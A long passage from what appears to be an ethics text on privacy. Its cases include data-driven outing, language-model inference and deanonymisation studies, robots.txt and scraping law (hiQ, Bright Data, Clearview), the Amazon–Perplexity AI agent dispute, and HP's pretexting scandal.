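In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic newsletter, claimed that Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill, who had just resigned as general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, had used the gay dating app Grindr on "a near-daily basis" (Checketts 2023, *Outing Gay Priests*). The Pillar said it had obtained commercially available app data from a vendor. The data had no names attached, but the newsletter's reporters linked one phone to Burrill because it kept appearing at places where he lived and worked.

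Nissenbaum's parameters suggest that Burrill had a complaint about how The Pillar learned what it reported, even though the data was for sale and nobody had to break into his phone or read a message. He would have no such complaint if available facts were free to combine. A dating app needs a user's location to show him people nearby, and he shares it for that purpose. The Pillar was a different recipient, got the data through a commercial sale, and derived a new type of information from it, about a man's sexual life. Nissenbaum discusses a close parallel. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when he chooses to post it, the norm also counts against Facebook inferring it by analysing his friends.

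The Pillar also published more than its evidence supported. Checketts, a theologian, points out that The Pillar called its own evidence circumstantial. Records like these can show that a phone used an app at a certain place, but not what its owner did there. Checketts says that the article then linked use of the app to the sexual abuse of minors, without any evidence that Burrill had abused anyone. Solove's worry about misleading portraits applies here, because each further inference from the data was less certain than the one before, and the last was the most damaging.

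Burrill's critics can reply that Catholics had an interest in knowing, because he had promised celibacy and held high office in the church. Checketts accepts that a priest's use of such an app causes scandal. But he argues that private wrongdoing should become public only when it is a matter of injustice and threatens the common good, and he thinks The Pillar was wrong to expose Burrill. Even someone who disagrees about Burrill should be uneasy about the method, because a vendor's data set also contains the movements of people who used the same apps and held no office, and whoever has it can track them too. Allen objects to the same kind of over-collection by spies, on a smaller scale.

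### When a program does the work

The Pillar needed a vendor and some skilled analysts. Language models have since made much of this work cheap, at least when the raw material is text. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues asked several models to guess personal attributes such as location, income and sex from public comments by 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and the team estimated that it cost about one hundredth as much as human readers. The researchers had to rely on human judgement for the correct answers, so the study shows that a model can match careful readers but doesn't show that it can find what they would miss.

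To test whether people can anticipate such inferences, Synthia Wang and colleagues showed 240 American participants short texts in a 2025 survey and asked what a model could infer from them. Participants did only a little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to prevent an inference, they succeeded in 28 percent of cases. This weakens the argument that people who publish something accept whatever follows from it. Ben can't have consented to Anna learning about his debts from a café review if he had no idea the review could help reveal them.

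Language models can also link accounts that people meant to keep apart. In early 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported on a system that extracts identifying details from what someone writes under a pseudonym, searches for similar profiles, and then reasons about the most likely matches. They tested it on accounts whose owners they already knew. One test matched users of the technology forum Hacker News with their LinkedIn profiles, and another matched two halves of one person's Reddit history. When set so that 90 percent of its answers were correct, the system found at best 68 percent of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

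If such a system were this accurate on 1,000 pseudonymous accounts, it would name about 680 owners correctly and attach the wrong name to about 75 accounts. Those 75 people may have a stronger complaint than the rest, because they could be blamed for opinions they never expressed. Real performance may well be lower for people who are trying to hide, because the researchers needed accounts with known owners. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile isn't being careful, and when the researchers split one person's history in two, that person had no reason to disguise either half.

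Cheap aggregation undermines part of the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Medico case. Because the government had spent money compiling the rap sheets, the justices inferred that their contents were not freely available. That inference no longer holds if a program can compile a comparable file for a few dollars. Someone might conclude that people have lost whatever claim they had against such compilation, because nobody can now expect scattered facts to stay scattered.

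Easier access to court records ends a person's claim against having them compiled only if that claim depended on the effort of searching. A person who locks her diary in a drawer doesn't lose her claim to keep it private when lockpicks become cheap. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody was entitled to open the drawer, while anyone was entitled to visit the courthouse. But in practice that permission was limited to looking up a particular case for a reason of one's own, and few people would have agreed to let anyone compile a file on every neighbour. Nobody had to state the limit while compiling such files was difficult. Now that it is easy, inquirers have to observe the limit deliberately, or lawmakers have to set one.

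Combining information about a person can harm them even when nobody sets out to compile it. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, describe a cancer survivor who, under her country's law, need not declare her old diagnosis to an insurer. She tells a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return. Later the chatbot, with its memory feature on, helps her with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. KC and colleagues call this harm compositional because each step is lawful, the outcome depends on all of them, and the result breaks the norms under which she confided in the chatbot.

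The example is invented, and it shows more clearly that she was harmed than that she was wronged. She submitted the form herself, and the insurer may not have known what its software had picked up. The insurer still has some responsibility, because it chose a method that can penalise people for an illness they are entitled not to mention. The chatbot's developer could also have prevented the harm by making the chatbot ask users before putting something they confided in one conversation into a document for a stranger.

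### Nobody can object to a thought

Anna might still say that she only drew a conclusion. Companies that analyse customer data make a similar defence when they appeal to their right to think, do research and use what they own. The defence has some merit. In a story that Nissenbaum takes from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, a priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he heard had committed a murder. Another guest later says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who heard both remarks knows that this guest is a murderer. The priest has wronged him badly, but the listeners have not, since they couldn't help understanding what they heard.

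It would be different if a listener had heard only the priest's remark and then searched the parish registers to find out who the man was. The listener would then be inquiring, and the murderer could object to the steps he took without claiming any right over the listener's thoughts. That objection would be weak, since the listener has a good reason to want to catch a murderer. Anna was inquiring in the same way if she went from the review to the photograph to the charity's website because she wanted to know what Ben wasn't telling her.

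A shop that already holds its customers' purchase records is a harder case, because it doesn't need to collect anything more. Suppose a friend realises that you are pregnant because you have stopped drinking and keep cancelling morning appointments. Even if she worked this out deliberately, it seems absurd to say that she wronged you. If she may reason from what she legitimately knows, it is not obvious why Target may not do the same with its purchase records.

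The best reason for treating the friend and the company differently is that a rule against the friend's reasoning would be intolerable. She would have to police her own thoughts, and she could hardly be your friend without noticing how you are. A company gives up much less if it can't run a pregnancy analysis on millions of customers, and the analysis stores predictions that its staff can use, sell or leak. So people have no claim against inferences as such, but they can have a claim against someone's collecting facts to make an inference, or running a program that draws such inferences about everyone.

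Ben's own claim is weaker than this suggests, because he is about to sign a lease with Anna. People who will be jointly liable for rent normally expect to hear about each other's debts, so she is an appropriate recipient of this information. He can object instead to the transmission principle, because she could have asked him and should have heard it from him.

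## Is information on a website free for anyone, or any program, to collect?

A company that reads flat-hunters' public posts for landlords will probably get them by **scraping**, which means collecting information from websites automatically. Suppose one of the posts is Ben's review of the café on Mill Street. The review site may object because the scraper uses its servers and copies its pages. Ben may object too, because he wrote the review for people choosing where to have coffee. Neither can give permission on the other's behalf, but most lawsuits over scraping have been between a site and a scraper, without the people who wrote the posts.

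### A request in a text file

In 1994, when automated programs were overwhelming his website, Martijn Koster proposed that site owners publish their wishes for such programs in a file called robots.txt. Search engines adopted the idea, and according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, slides for a standards workshop, it worked as an unofficial standard for more than 20 years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as a proposed standard called RFC 9309.

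A crawler is a program that visits web pages one after another. A well-behaved crawler reads a site's robots.txt file before it reads anything else. The review site's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /reviews/
Allow: /reviews/help
```

In the first line, the owner names a crawler, and in the second asks it to stay out of every page whose address begins with "/reviews/". The third line exempts the help page, which works because the longest rule that matches an address takes priority. The file has no rules for other crawlers, so they may go anywhere. The owner could address all crawlers by replacing the name with an asterisk. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1 percent of the files in its sample contained only general rules of that kind.

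If ExampleBot requests the reviews anyway, the server sends them, unless the owner has also installed software that blocks the bot. The standard, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, describes the rules as "not a form of access authorization". The file is also public, so an owner who lists a private folder in it shows anyone who reads it where the folder is.

Ignoring a robots.txt file is therefore more like ignoring a "no junk mail" sign than like forcing a lock. Someone who pushes a leaflet through the letterbox hasn't broken in, but she has knowingly used another person's property against his wishes, and she needs some reason to do that. How good the reason must be depends on why he objects.

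Cost is one of the better reasons to object to automated collection. A crawler that requests ten pages a second makes 864,000 requests a day. If a small forum's readers view 20,000 pages a day, its server would send the crawler about 43 times as many pages as it sends them, and the volunteer who runs the forum would pay for the extra traffic.

Publishers also worry that AI companies will use their pages to answer readers who then never visit. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study in which the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent. When it didn't, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Simple questions may both produce more summaries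 and need fewer clicks.

Some requests deserve little respect. A government department might use robots.txt to keep an archive from saving statements that the department later wants to deny making. An archivist would have a good enough reason to ignore the file and copy the statements.

There seems to be good reason to give some weight to a website owner's request that programs leave his pages alone, though other reasons can outweigh it. If such requests counted for nothing, an owner who wanted people but not programs to read his pages couldn't have both. A scraper might reply that anyone who publishes a page has agreed to its being read, and that an owner who wants limits can require a password, but a password also shuts out human readers.

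However, it is still the site owner's request. If the review site welcomes every crawler, Ben still hasn't agreed to anything, and if it excludes them all, he might be sorry that fewer people will find his review.

### Whether AI crawlers comply

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested bots against rules of increasing strictness, from a request to slow down to a request to stay out altogether. Under the strictest rule, a bot should fetch nothing except robots.txt itself, so the researchers scored each bot by the share of its requests that were for that file. A bot that fetched the file twice and eight other pages would score 0.2. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. The crawlers that companies use to improve their search rankings complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. The researchers found this surprising, given press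 reports of AI bots ignoring the rules.

Other studies have had roughly similar results. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises one that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found the major AI crawlers generally obey. Some apparent violations came from spoofing, in which one bot gives another's name. But a scraper that poses as an ordinary browser won't show up under its own name in these measurements, so they are better evidence about companies that identify their crawlers than about scraping as a whole.

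Even a company that wants to comply may find the rules unclear. OpenAI, for example, uses a crawler called GPTBot to collect training data and another program, ChatGPT-User, to fetch pages when a user asks a question. A website owner who excludes GPTBot hasn't mentioned ChatGPT-User and may not know that it exists.

Robots.txt was designed to tell crawlers which pages they may visit, but many site owners now care more about what happens to the pages afterwards. *terms.txt* reports that restrictions on AI crawlers were almost non-existent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5 percent of the text in large collections used for AI training, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to agree on a vocabulary for preferences about use, so that an owner could, for instance, allow search and refuse training.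 Such a preference would still be only a request, but an AI company could no longer say that it hadn't understood what the owner wanted.

*terms.txt* questions the value of files that merely declare a preference, and proposes a protocol for consent and payment instead. The protocol would give site owners more leverage, but the payment would go to the site rather than to Ben, and his interest in his review is not mainly financial.

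### hiQ v. LinkedIn

The American court case between hiQ Labs and LinkedIn over scraping went through several stages, and hiQ lost in the end. People who defend scraping often say that hiQ won and that the ruling made scraping legal.

HiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of them to employers. One product, Keeper, predicted which employees were most at risk of being recruited away. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop and warning that further scraping would break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". HiQ sued. That August a judge granted it a preliminary injunction, which required LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and remove any technical barriers between hiQ and the public profiles while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order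 in 2019.

In 2021 the Supreme Court set the appeal ruling aside and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren v. United States*, which it had just decided. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he could use for work. The justices held that he hadn't broken the CFAA. They described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a system, or a part of it. Van Buren was able to enter the database, so his motive didn't matter. A driver whose details he sold would still have had a serious complaint against him, but not under the CFAA.

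In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reached the same result as before. It distinguished computers open to everyone, computers that require permission the person has been given (the gate is up), and computers that require permission the person has not been given (the gate is down). A public web page has no gate, so the judges thought the idea of access "without authorization" didn't fit it.

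The law firm Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again* presents the ruling as a holding that automated copying of public pages doesn't violate the CFAA. The judges said only that it was "likely" that collecting public data is not unauthorised access. They were reviewing a temporary order, and because hiQ might have gone out of business without it, the company needed only to raise "serious questions" about the law. The judges also said that a site might still sue a scraper for trespass, copyright infringement, breach of contract or breach of privacy, among other things.

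LinkedIn won on contract grounds a few months later. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had broken the user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who used fake accounts. HiQ could still argue that LinkedIn had tolerated the scraping for years, and LinkedIn employees had been going to hiQ's conferences since 2015. The companies settled that December, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

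Neither company was well placed to speak for the people in the profiles. LinkedIn said it was protecting its members' privacy, but the appeal judges noted that it had developed a similar analytics tool itself, and thought members' expectations of privacy in public profiles "uncertain at best". More than 50 million members had used a setting that stops LinkedIn from notifying their connections when they edit their profiles. Someone who quietly updates her list of skills may be looking for a new job and hoping her employer won't notice. If Keeper flags her as likely to leave, she has a complaint, and it would be just as strong if LinkedIn had sold the prediction.

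She could have hidden her profile from the public, which weakens her complaint. But then recruiters outside her network couldn't have found her either, so hiding it would have defeated much of the purpose of having one.

### Logged out and logged in

A scraper that reads public pages without an account doesn't bypass any access barrier, so under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the CFAA probably doesn't apply. A scraper that guesses or steals a password does bypass one. A person who logs in to her own account and copies what it shows her, against the site's terms, falls between these cases. The site has let her in, so Van Buren's case suggests that she isn't hacking. But she accepted the terms when she opened the account, and the site can sue her for breaking them.

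Two lawsuits against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, showed how much it matters whether a scraper is logged in to an account. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen, who had also presided over hiQ's case, ruled against Meta. He found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out, and that Meta had no evidence that the company had collected anything while logged in. Meta dropped the rest of its case the following month.

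In May 2024 another judge in the same district, William Alsup, dismissed the first complaint by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data. X's users own their posts and only license them to X. Alsup thought that if X could stop everyone else from copying the posts, it would in effect be running a private copyright system over other people's work.

This is a good argument against X, but it helps Bright Data less than it appears to. If a site has little say over Ben's posts because they are his, Ben would seem to have more say. Alsup didn't have to consider what Ben might say, since Ben wasn't suing.

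### Faces on public pages

The company Clearview AI has scraped photographs of faces from public web pages and turned each into measurements that a computer can compare. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get back matching pictures, with links to where they appeared. In a press release about a 2022 settlement, Clearview AI said its database held more than 20 billion images.

Several sites, including Facebook and Twitter, told Clearview in 2020 to stop collecting their pictures. If Facebook had instead sold Clearview a licence to collect them, it would have had no grounds to complain. But a woman who had never joined either site, and whose friend had posted a photograph of her at a wedding, would still have had as strong a complaint as before. She had agreed to nothing, and strangers could now use her face to learn her name. In the terms of contextual integrity, both the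 recipient and the type of information have changed.

Clearview's best defence is that its product helps the police find criminals and identify victims. That may justify some searches, but Clearview made them possible by collecting the faces of a great many people whom nobody suspects of anything.

European regulators have mostly sided with the people whose pictures Clearview collected. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch regulator said earlier fines hadn't changed Clearview's behaviour, and that it was looking into whether the company's directors could be personally liable.

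The British case has taken longer. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies, and a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from October 19 to 21, 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argues that working for foreign police doesn't exempt a company from British data protection law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

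Clearview also argues that it doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This matters because British law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the UK. The argument has some plausibility, since an officer may search for a face only once, but that search can return photographs taken over ten years in a dozen places. The officer then learns much of what he would have learned by following the person around, because Clearview's software had been collecting photographs all that time.

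In the United States, people in the photos have relied mainly on an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before they collect measurements of someone's face. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law, and in the 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies. The company admitted no liability, paid $250,000 towards legal fees, and said that its business would not change.

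Other plaintiffs brought class actions on behalf of everyone whose face Clearview had collected. Their lawyers negotiated a settlement that gave the plaintiffs a claim to 23 percent of the company's value instead of cash. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago threw it out. Wood (2026), in *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, reports that the judges called the benefits "meager" and said that someone representing the nationwide class should have agreed to the deal before the lower court approved it. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, adds that they thought the deal's main purpose was to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment later. The remedy was also odd because the woman at the wedding would have received the most if Clearview had prospered by doing what she objected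 to.

### When the user says yes and the site says no

In the Clearview case, a site's permission could not replace a person's. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity raises the question of whether a person's permission is enough without the site's.

Suppose Anna asks an AI agent to find a birthday present for Ben and order it through her Amazon account. She has told the agent to use her account and password, but Amazon has told the agent's maker to keep the agent off its site.

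Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI agent called the Assistant. According to the appeal judges, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of what the user's browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused the company of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf and of refusing to stop when asked.

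In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that on the judge's view an agent's access may be unlawful even if the user has allowed it. The Ninth Circuit had set a precedent in 2016 by ruling against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's Facebook data with passwords they had given it and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared this to a man borrowing the key to a friend's safe deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him, his friend's permission doesn't entitle him to go back in.

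The Ninth Circuit paused the order within days and heard the appeal in June. According to a report on Stockopedia, one judge, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key, and said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On August 4 the court cancelled the order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's central reasoning that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person" under the statute. On this reasoning, the users were accessing Amazon through their own computers, so Perplexity hadn't accessed it.

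The judges said this covered only the meaning of "access" in the CFAA, on the facts before them, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asks where this leaves the users. If Anna is the one who accessed Amazon, she may be the one Amazon can sue.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which said that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeal judges. Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI system made by Meta, from its store. In the latest ruling, around December 1, the trial judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go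 ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The August decision had relied on users reaching Amazon through their own computers, so the outcome may now depend on how the software works on each device.

Anna's permission settles any complaint she might have had, whoever is legally doing the accessing. Amazon's complaint is separate, and its strength depends on why Amazon excludes the agent. Perplexity says the true reason is advertising, which AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see. If so, Amazon's case is weak, because a shop can't reasonably demand that customers study its posters on the way to the till. A blind customer may already use software that reads the pages aloud, and few people would think Amazon could fairly ban it.

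Amazon also says that the Assistant creates security risks, which is a better reason. Perplexity's servers have access to Anna's account, and a fault or break-in there could affect all the Assistant's users at once. Amazon would then have to deal with the stolen accounts and false orders. The blind customer's software is a weaker comparison here if it runs entirely on her own machine.

The screenshots may also include information about people who haven't agreed to anything. If Anna once had a present delivered to Ben's sister, her account holds the sister's name and address. Sending them to Perplexity would matter little if the company used the screenshot to place the order and then deleted it, but it would matter more if the company kept it. Neither Anna nor Amazon can waive the sister's claim.

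An agent with a user's permission can still take a choice away from the site, and one with nobody's permission raises further problems. Amazon can admit the Assistant, refuse it or set conditions only if the Assistant identifies itself. If it passes for an ordinary browser, Perplexity has got its way by hiding a fact it knew Amazon cared about.

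## Is it wrong to use a false identity to get information?

**Pretexting** is obtaining information by pretending to be someone else or by giving a false reason. For example, someone might call a phone company and claim to be one of its customers. This goes further than a program that hides what it is by passing for an ordinary browser, because the caller tells a lie.

Suppose a man rings the clinic that treats Ben's sister, says he is Ben, and asks when her next appointment is. The receptionist tells him. The sister can object that a stranger has learned about her treatment. Ben can object that the man used his name, which may make the clinic suspicious the next time Ben himself rings. The receptionist can object that the man lied to her and got her to break a confidence she meant to keep, for which she might lose her job.

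These complaints don't always occur together. If the caller invents a doctor instead of posing as Ben, he impersonates nobody real, but he still deceives the receptionist and learns about the sister. If the receptionist recognizes the lie and hangs up, the sister loses no privacy, but the caller has still lied to the receptionist and misused Ben's name. When someone poses as Ben to get Ben's own phone records, Ben can object both to the impersonation and to the loss of his privacy, so the two complaints are easy to confuse.

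### The leak at Hewlett-Packard

In 2005 and 2006, investigators for the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) used pretexting to try to find out which of the company's directors was talking to the press. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing about this in September 2006. The transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), contains sworn testimony and quotes many of the company's internal emails.

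HP had tried asking first. In early 2005 its outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, questioned the directors one at a time. Nobody confessed, and George Keyworth was among those who denied leaking. Patricia Dunn, who became chairman soon afterwards, testified that seven of the nine directors told her privately that the leaks should be her top priority after finding a new chief executive. But the board never voted to investigate.

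HP's finance chief sent Dunn to the security department, which sent her to Ron DeLia, a private investigator who had worked almost exclusively for HP for eight or nine years. His inquiry ran from April to August 2005 and failed to identify the leaker. HP began a second investigation after new leaks in January 2006, one of which Dunn said might have moved another company's share price by as much as 8 percent. Dunn suggested an outside firm, but the general counsel, Ann Baskins, gave the job to Kevin Hunsaker, HP's ethics lawyer, who brought DeLia back.

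DeLia ordered phone records from a firm called Action Research Group, which got them from smaller contractors. Anthony Gentilucci, who managed HP's investigations, explained in an email that the callers approached phone operators "under some ruse". He added that "the operator should not give it out, and that person is liable", so he seems to have blamed the operator who believed the lie.

By one congressman's count, the targets were seven directors, nine reporters, two employees and various relatives. The contractors obtained records for Keyworth's wife's phone, the couple's home line and their fax machine, as well as a month of calls by Dawn Kawamoto, a reporter at the technology news site CNET. They also obtained Dunn's records. HP's team followed people, planned to go through their rubbish, and studied whether it could place undercover clerical staff in newsrooms. It also invented a disgruntled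 employee named Jacob and used his name to email Kawamoto an attachment containing tracing software, hoping she would forward it to Keyworth.

### Who approved it and who objected

Two HP investigators objected to the pretexting. In February 2006 Vincent Nye wrote to Gentilucci that it was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal", and asked him to stop it. Fred Adler went to his manager, who took the matter to Hunsaker. Company lawyers assured them that the method was legal. The subcommittee's chairman said that the only formal legal opinion his staff could find came from DeLia's lawyer, and that a law clerk had written it. Hunsaker had not pressed the question. When Gentilucci told him that the practice was "on the edge", he replied, "I shouldn't have asked." Adler saw nothing wrong with the tracing software, which had been his idea.

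Witnesses disagreed about how much Dunn knew. She testified she had thought phone records were publicly available, and that she learned only in the summer of 2006 that investigators had impersonated people. DeLia told Sonsini's firm he had no doubt that he had explained impersonation to her. In notes from June 2005, Baskins mentioned calling phone carriers and using a pretext, and wrote questions beside Dunn's initials. Dunn certainly knew about Jacob in advance. She called the plan "very clever" in an email, a phrase she later said she regretted, and told the team to get approval from the chief executive, Mark Hurd.

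The investigators identified Keyworth as the leaker. Dunn testified that he was responsible for seven of ten unauthorised disclosures and later confessed to them. In May 2006 most of the board asked him to resign, and he refused. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned immediately and later challenged the investigators' methods. HP reviewed the methods and disclosed the pretexting to financial regulators in September. Keyworth resigned that month, and Dunn followed at the board's request. Baskins, Hunsaker and Gentilucci left in the week of the hearing. JURIST's *HP braces for 'pretexting' hearing after board chair resigns* (2006) reports that the company also hired a former federal prosecutor to review its standards of conduct.

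California's attorney general charged Dunn, Hunsaker, DeLia and two contractors with felonies in October 2006. In December HP settled the state's civil complaint for $14.5 million without admitting liability, and most of the money went into a fund for investigating privacy and piracy offences. The following March a judge dismissed the case against Dunn, while Hunsaker, DeLia and one contractor agreed to do community service to have their charges dropped. The other contractor, Bryan Wagner, who had supplied the Keyworths' records, pleaded guilty in federal court. In 2012 a judge sentenced him to three months in prison.

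### Was it wrong to look for the leaker?

Allen thinks that HP's mistake was "not spying per se, but the techniques and extent of spying". Companies may investigate misconduct that threatens their shareholders, and even the congressmen who attacked HP mostly agreed that it could look for the source of its leaks. Directors promise confidentiality, and a board can't discuss a takeover candidly if one member might call a reporter. Keyworth called his leaks harmless, but he had an interest in saying so.

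She also suggests that frank conversations, changes of personnel, ethics training or a threat to cut directors' pay might have stopped the leaks. The hearing makes frank conversations look less promising, because Sonsini had already spoken frankly to every director and Keyworth had lied to him. This helps HP's case for doing more than asking. Cutting everyone's pay would have punished at least eight people for what one of them did, although losing some pay is arguably a smaller burden than having a stranger read your wife's phone records.

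HP had other ways to investigate. Adler explained that employees sign an agreement allowing the company to search its network, including email and phone logs, so his team could check those without deceiving anyone. HP could also have given each director a slightly different version of a confidential document and waited to see which version reached the press. This would also be deceptive, but it would affect only people who had promised to keep the document secret, and it would reveal only whether they broke that promise.

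The board could also have asked its members to hand over their phone records. At the hearing, a congressman asked Dunn whether she would give him hers, and she said she would. When he said he wouldn't give her his, she replied that she hoped he had nothing to hide. Her reply shows the trouble with asking for volunteers, since a director who refuses in order to keep his calls to a cancer clinic private will look guilty. HP could have reduced the pressure by having a retired judge compare the records with reporters' numbers and report only the matches. A leaker might have avoided detection by using a friend's phone, but that would have worked against the pretexters too.

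Allen's verdict seems right about the directors, but the reporters' case is different because they had promised HP nothing. If Kawamoto made 15 calls a day, her records for January would show about 450 calls, and only a handful could have been to an HP director. The rest would identify her other sources, her friends and perhaps her doctor. HP could fairly question its directors, but it had no comparable claim to an answer from her, so targeting her would have been wrong even with a gentler technique.

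### Hiring someone else to lie

Dunn told the subcommittee, "I do not accept personal responsibility for what happened." She said that she had no staff and that directors must rely on what managers reasonably tell them. Gordon (2006), in *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal*, reports that Hurd apologised for the tactics but didn't take the blame either. Sonsini had relied on Baskins and Hunsaker, and Dunn thought Baskins was relying on Hunsaker. The callers could also have said that they were only doing what they were hired to do.

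If hiring someone to lie shifted responsibility to that person, anyone with enough money could benefit from a lie without doing anything wrong. It makes more sense to hold Wagner responsible for the calls he made, and to hold those who ordered or knowingly accepted the records responsible too, without reducing anyone's blame because more contractors were involved.

Still, a client isn't responsible for everything an investigator does. Suppose Anna hires a man to find out where Ben goes on Thursday evenings, and he also brings her a list of Ben's phone calls. She didn't ask for the list and may have had no reason to expect it. But she knows that phone companies don't give such lists to strangers. If she reads it without asking where it came from, she accepts the result of a deception she could easily have discovered.

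Dunn was in a worse position than Anna, because she had known for months that phone records were part of the investigation. The subcommittee's chairman asked what an executive would think if his staff brought him the last 300 calls made by the head of a rival company. Surely he would ask how they got them. Dunn did ask, repeatedly by her account, whether the methods were legal, and people she had reason to trust told her they were. That excuse makes her less blameworthy than Hunsaker, who was told about the ruse and dropped the subject. But she needed to know more than whether the methods were legal, and she could also have asked what the callers said to the phone companies.

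An investigator also has to consider the client. In 1999 Liam Youens, who had been obsessed with Amy Boyer for years, paid the online information broker Docusearch to find out where she worked. A subcontractor phoned Boyer, lied about her own identity and the reason for the call, and got the address. Allen writes that Youens followed Boyer home, but according to the New Hampshire Supreme Court he shot her as she left work. He then killed himself.

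Boyer's mother sued, and in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) the New Hampshire court ruled that investigators who sell information about someone owe that person reasonable care, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable risks of selling it. The court also held that getting a work address by a pretext call could break the state's consumer protection law, but that selling the address did not intrude on Boyer's privacy, because people can see where someone goes to work. Docusearch settled the following year for $85,000.

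Docusearch didn't know what Youens intended, but it had taken no serious steps to find out. The caller's lie also took away Boyer's best protection. If the caller had said that a man named Liam Youens wanted to know where she worked, Boyer could have refused to answer, and might have gone to the police.

### The law before and after

HP's lawyers had some basis for saying that pretexting was not generally unlawful. A 1999 federal law banned it for bank records, but no federal statute banned it as plainly for phone records. Still, the Federal Trade Commission treated it as a deceptive practice and had sued five sellers of phone records in May 2006. Another law forbade phone companies to release a customer's records without permission. California, where HP had its headquarters, already made it a crime to obtain a utility's customer records by false pretences, including impersonation. Sonsini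 admitted at the hearing that the investigators might well have broken that law.

The House committee unanimously approved a ban on phone-record pretexting in March 2006, but the bill was removed from the House schedule in May without explanation. Phone companies wanted a ban too, according to JURIST's *Wireless providers back pretexting ban at House hearing* (2006). Congress passed the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act in December 2006, and President George W. Bush signed it in January 2007.

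The Act makes it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to obtain confidential phone records by lying to a phone company's employees or customers. It also applies to people who buy or receive such records when they have reason to know that someone got them by fraud, so a client in Dunn's position would find it riskier to leave the details to others. The Act exempts lawful police and intelligence work. It covers only phone records, so the call to Boyer about her job would fall outside it.

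### When the facts are harmless

The New Hampshire judges objected to the lie even though the information it was used to get was no secret. Deception can be wrong because of what it does to the person who believes it. The receptionist at the clinic chose to help a brother look after his sister. She would not have chosen to help a stranger, and the caller got her to do it by controlling what she thought she was doing. This would be true even if he had only asked whether the clinic was open on Saturday.

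She would have told anybody the opening hours, so her complaint would be slight, but she would still have one, as Ben would if Anna lied to borrow his phone. Such lies also cause harm that no single caller notices. Organisations that often deal with pretexters demand more proof from everyone, and a widow trying to close her husband's phone account has to spend an afternoon finding his password.

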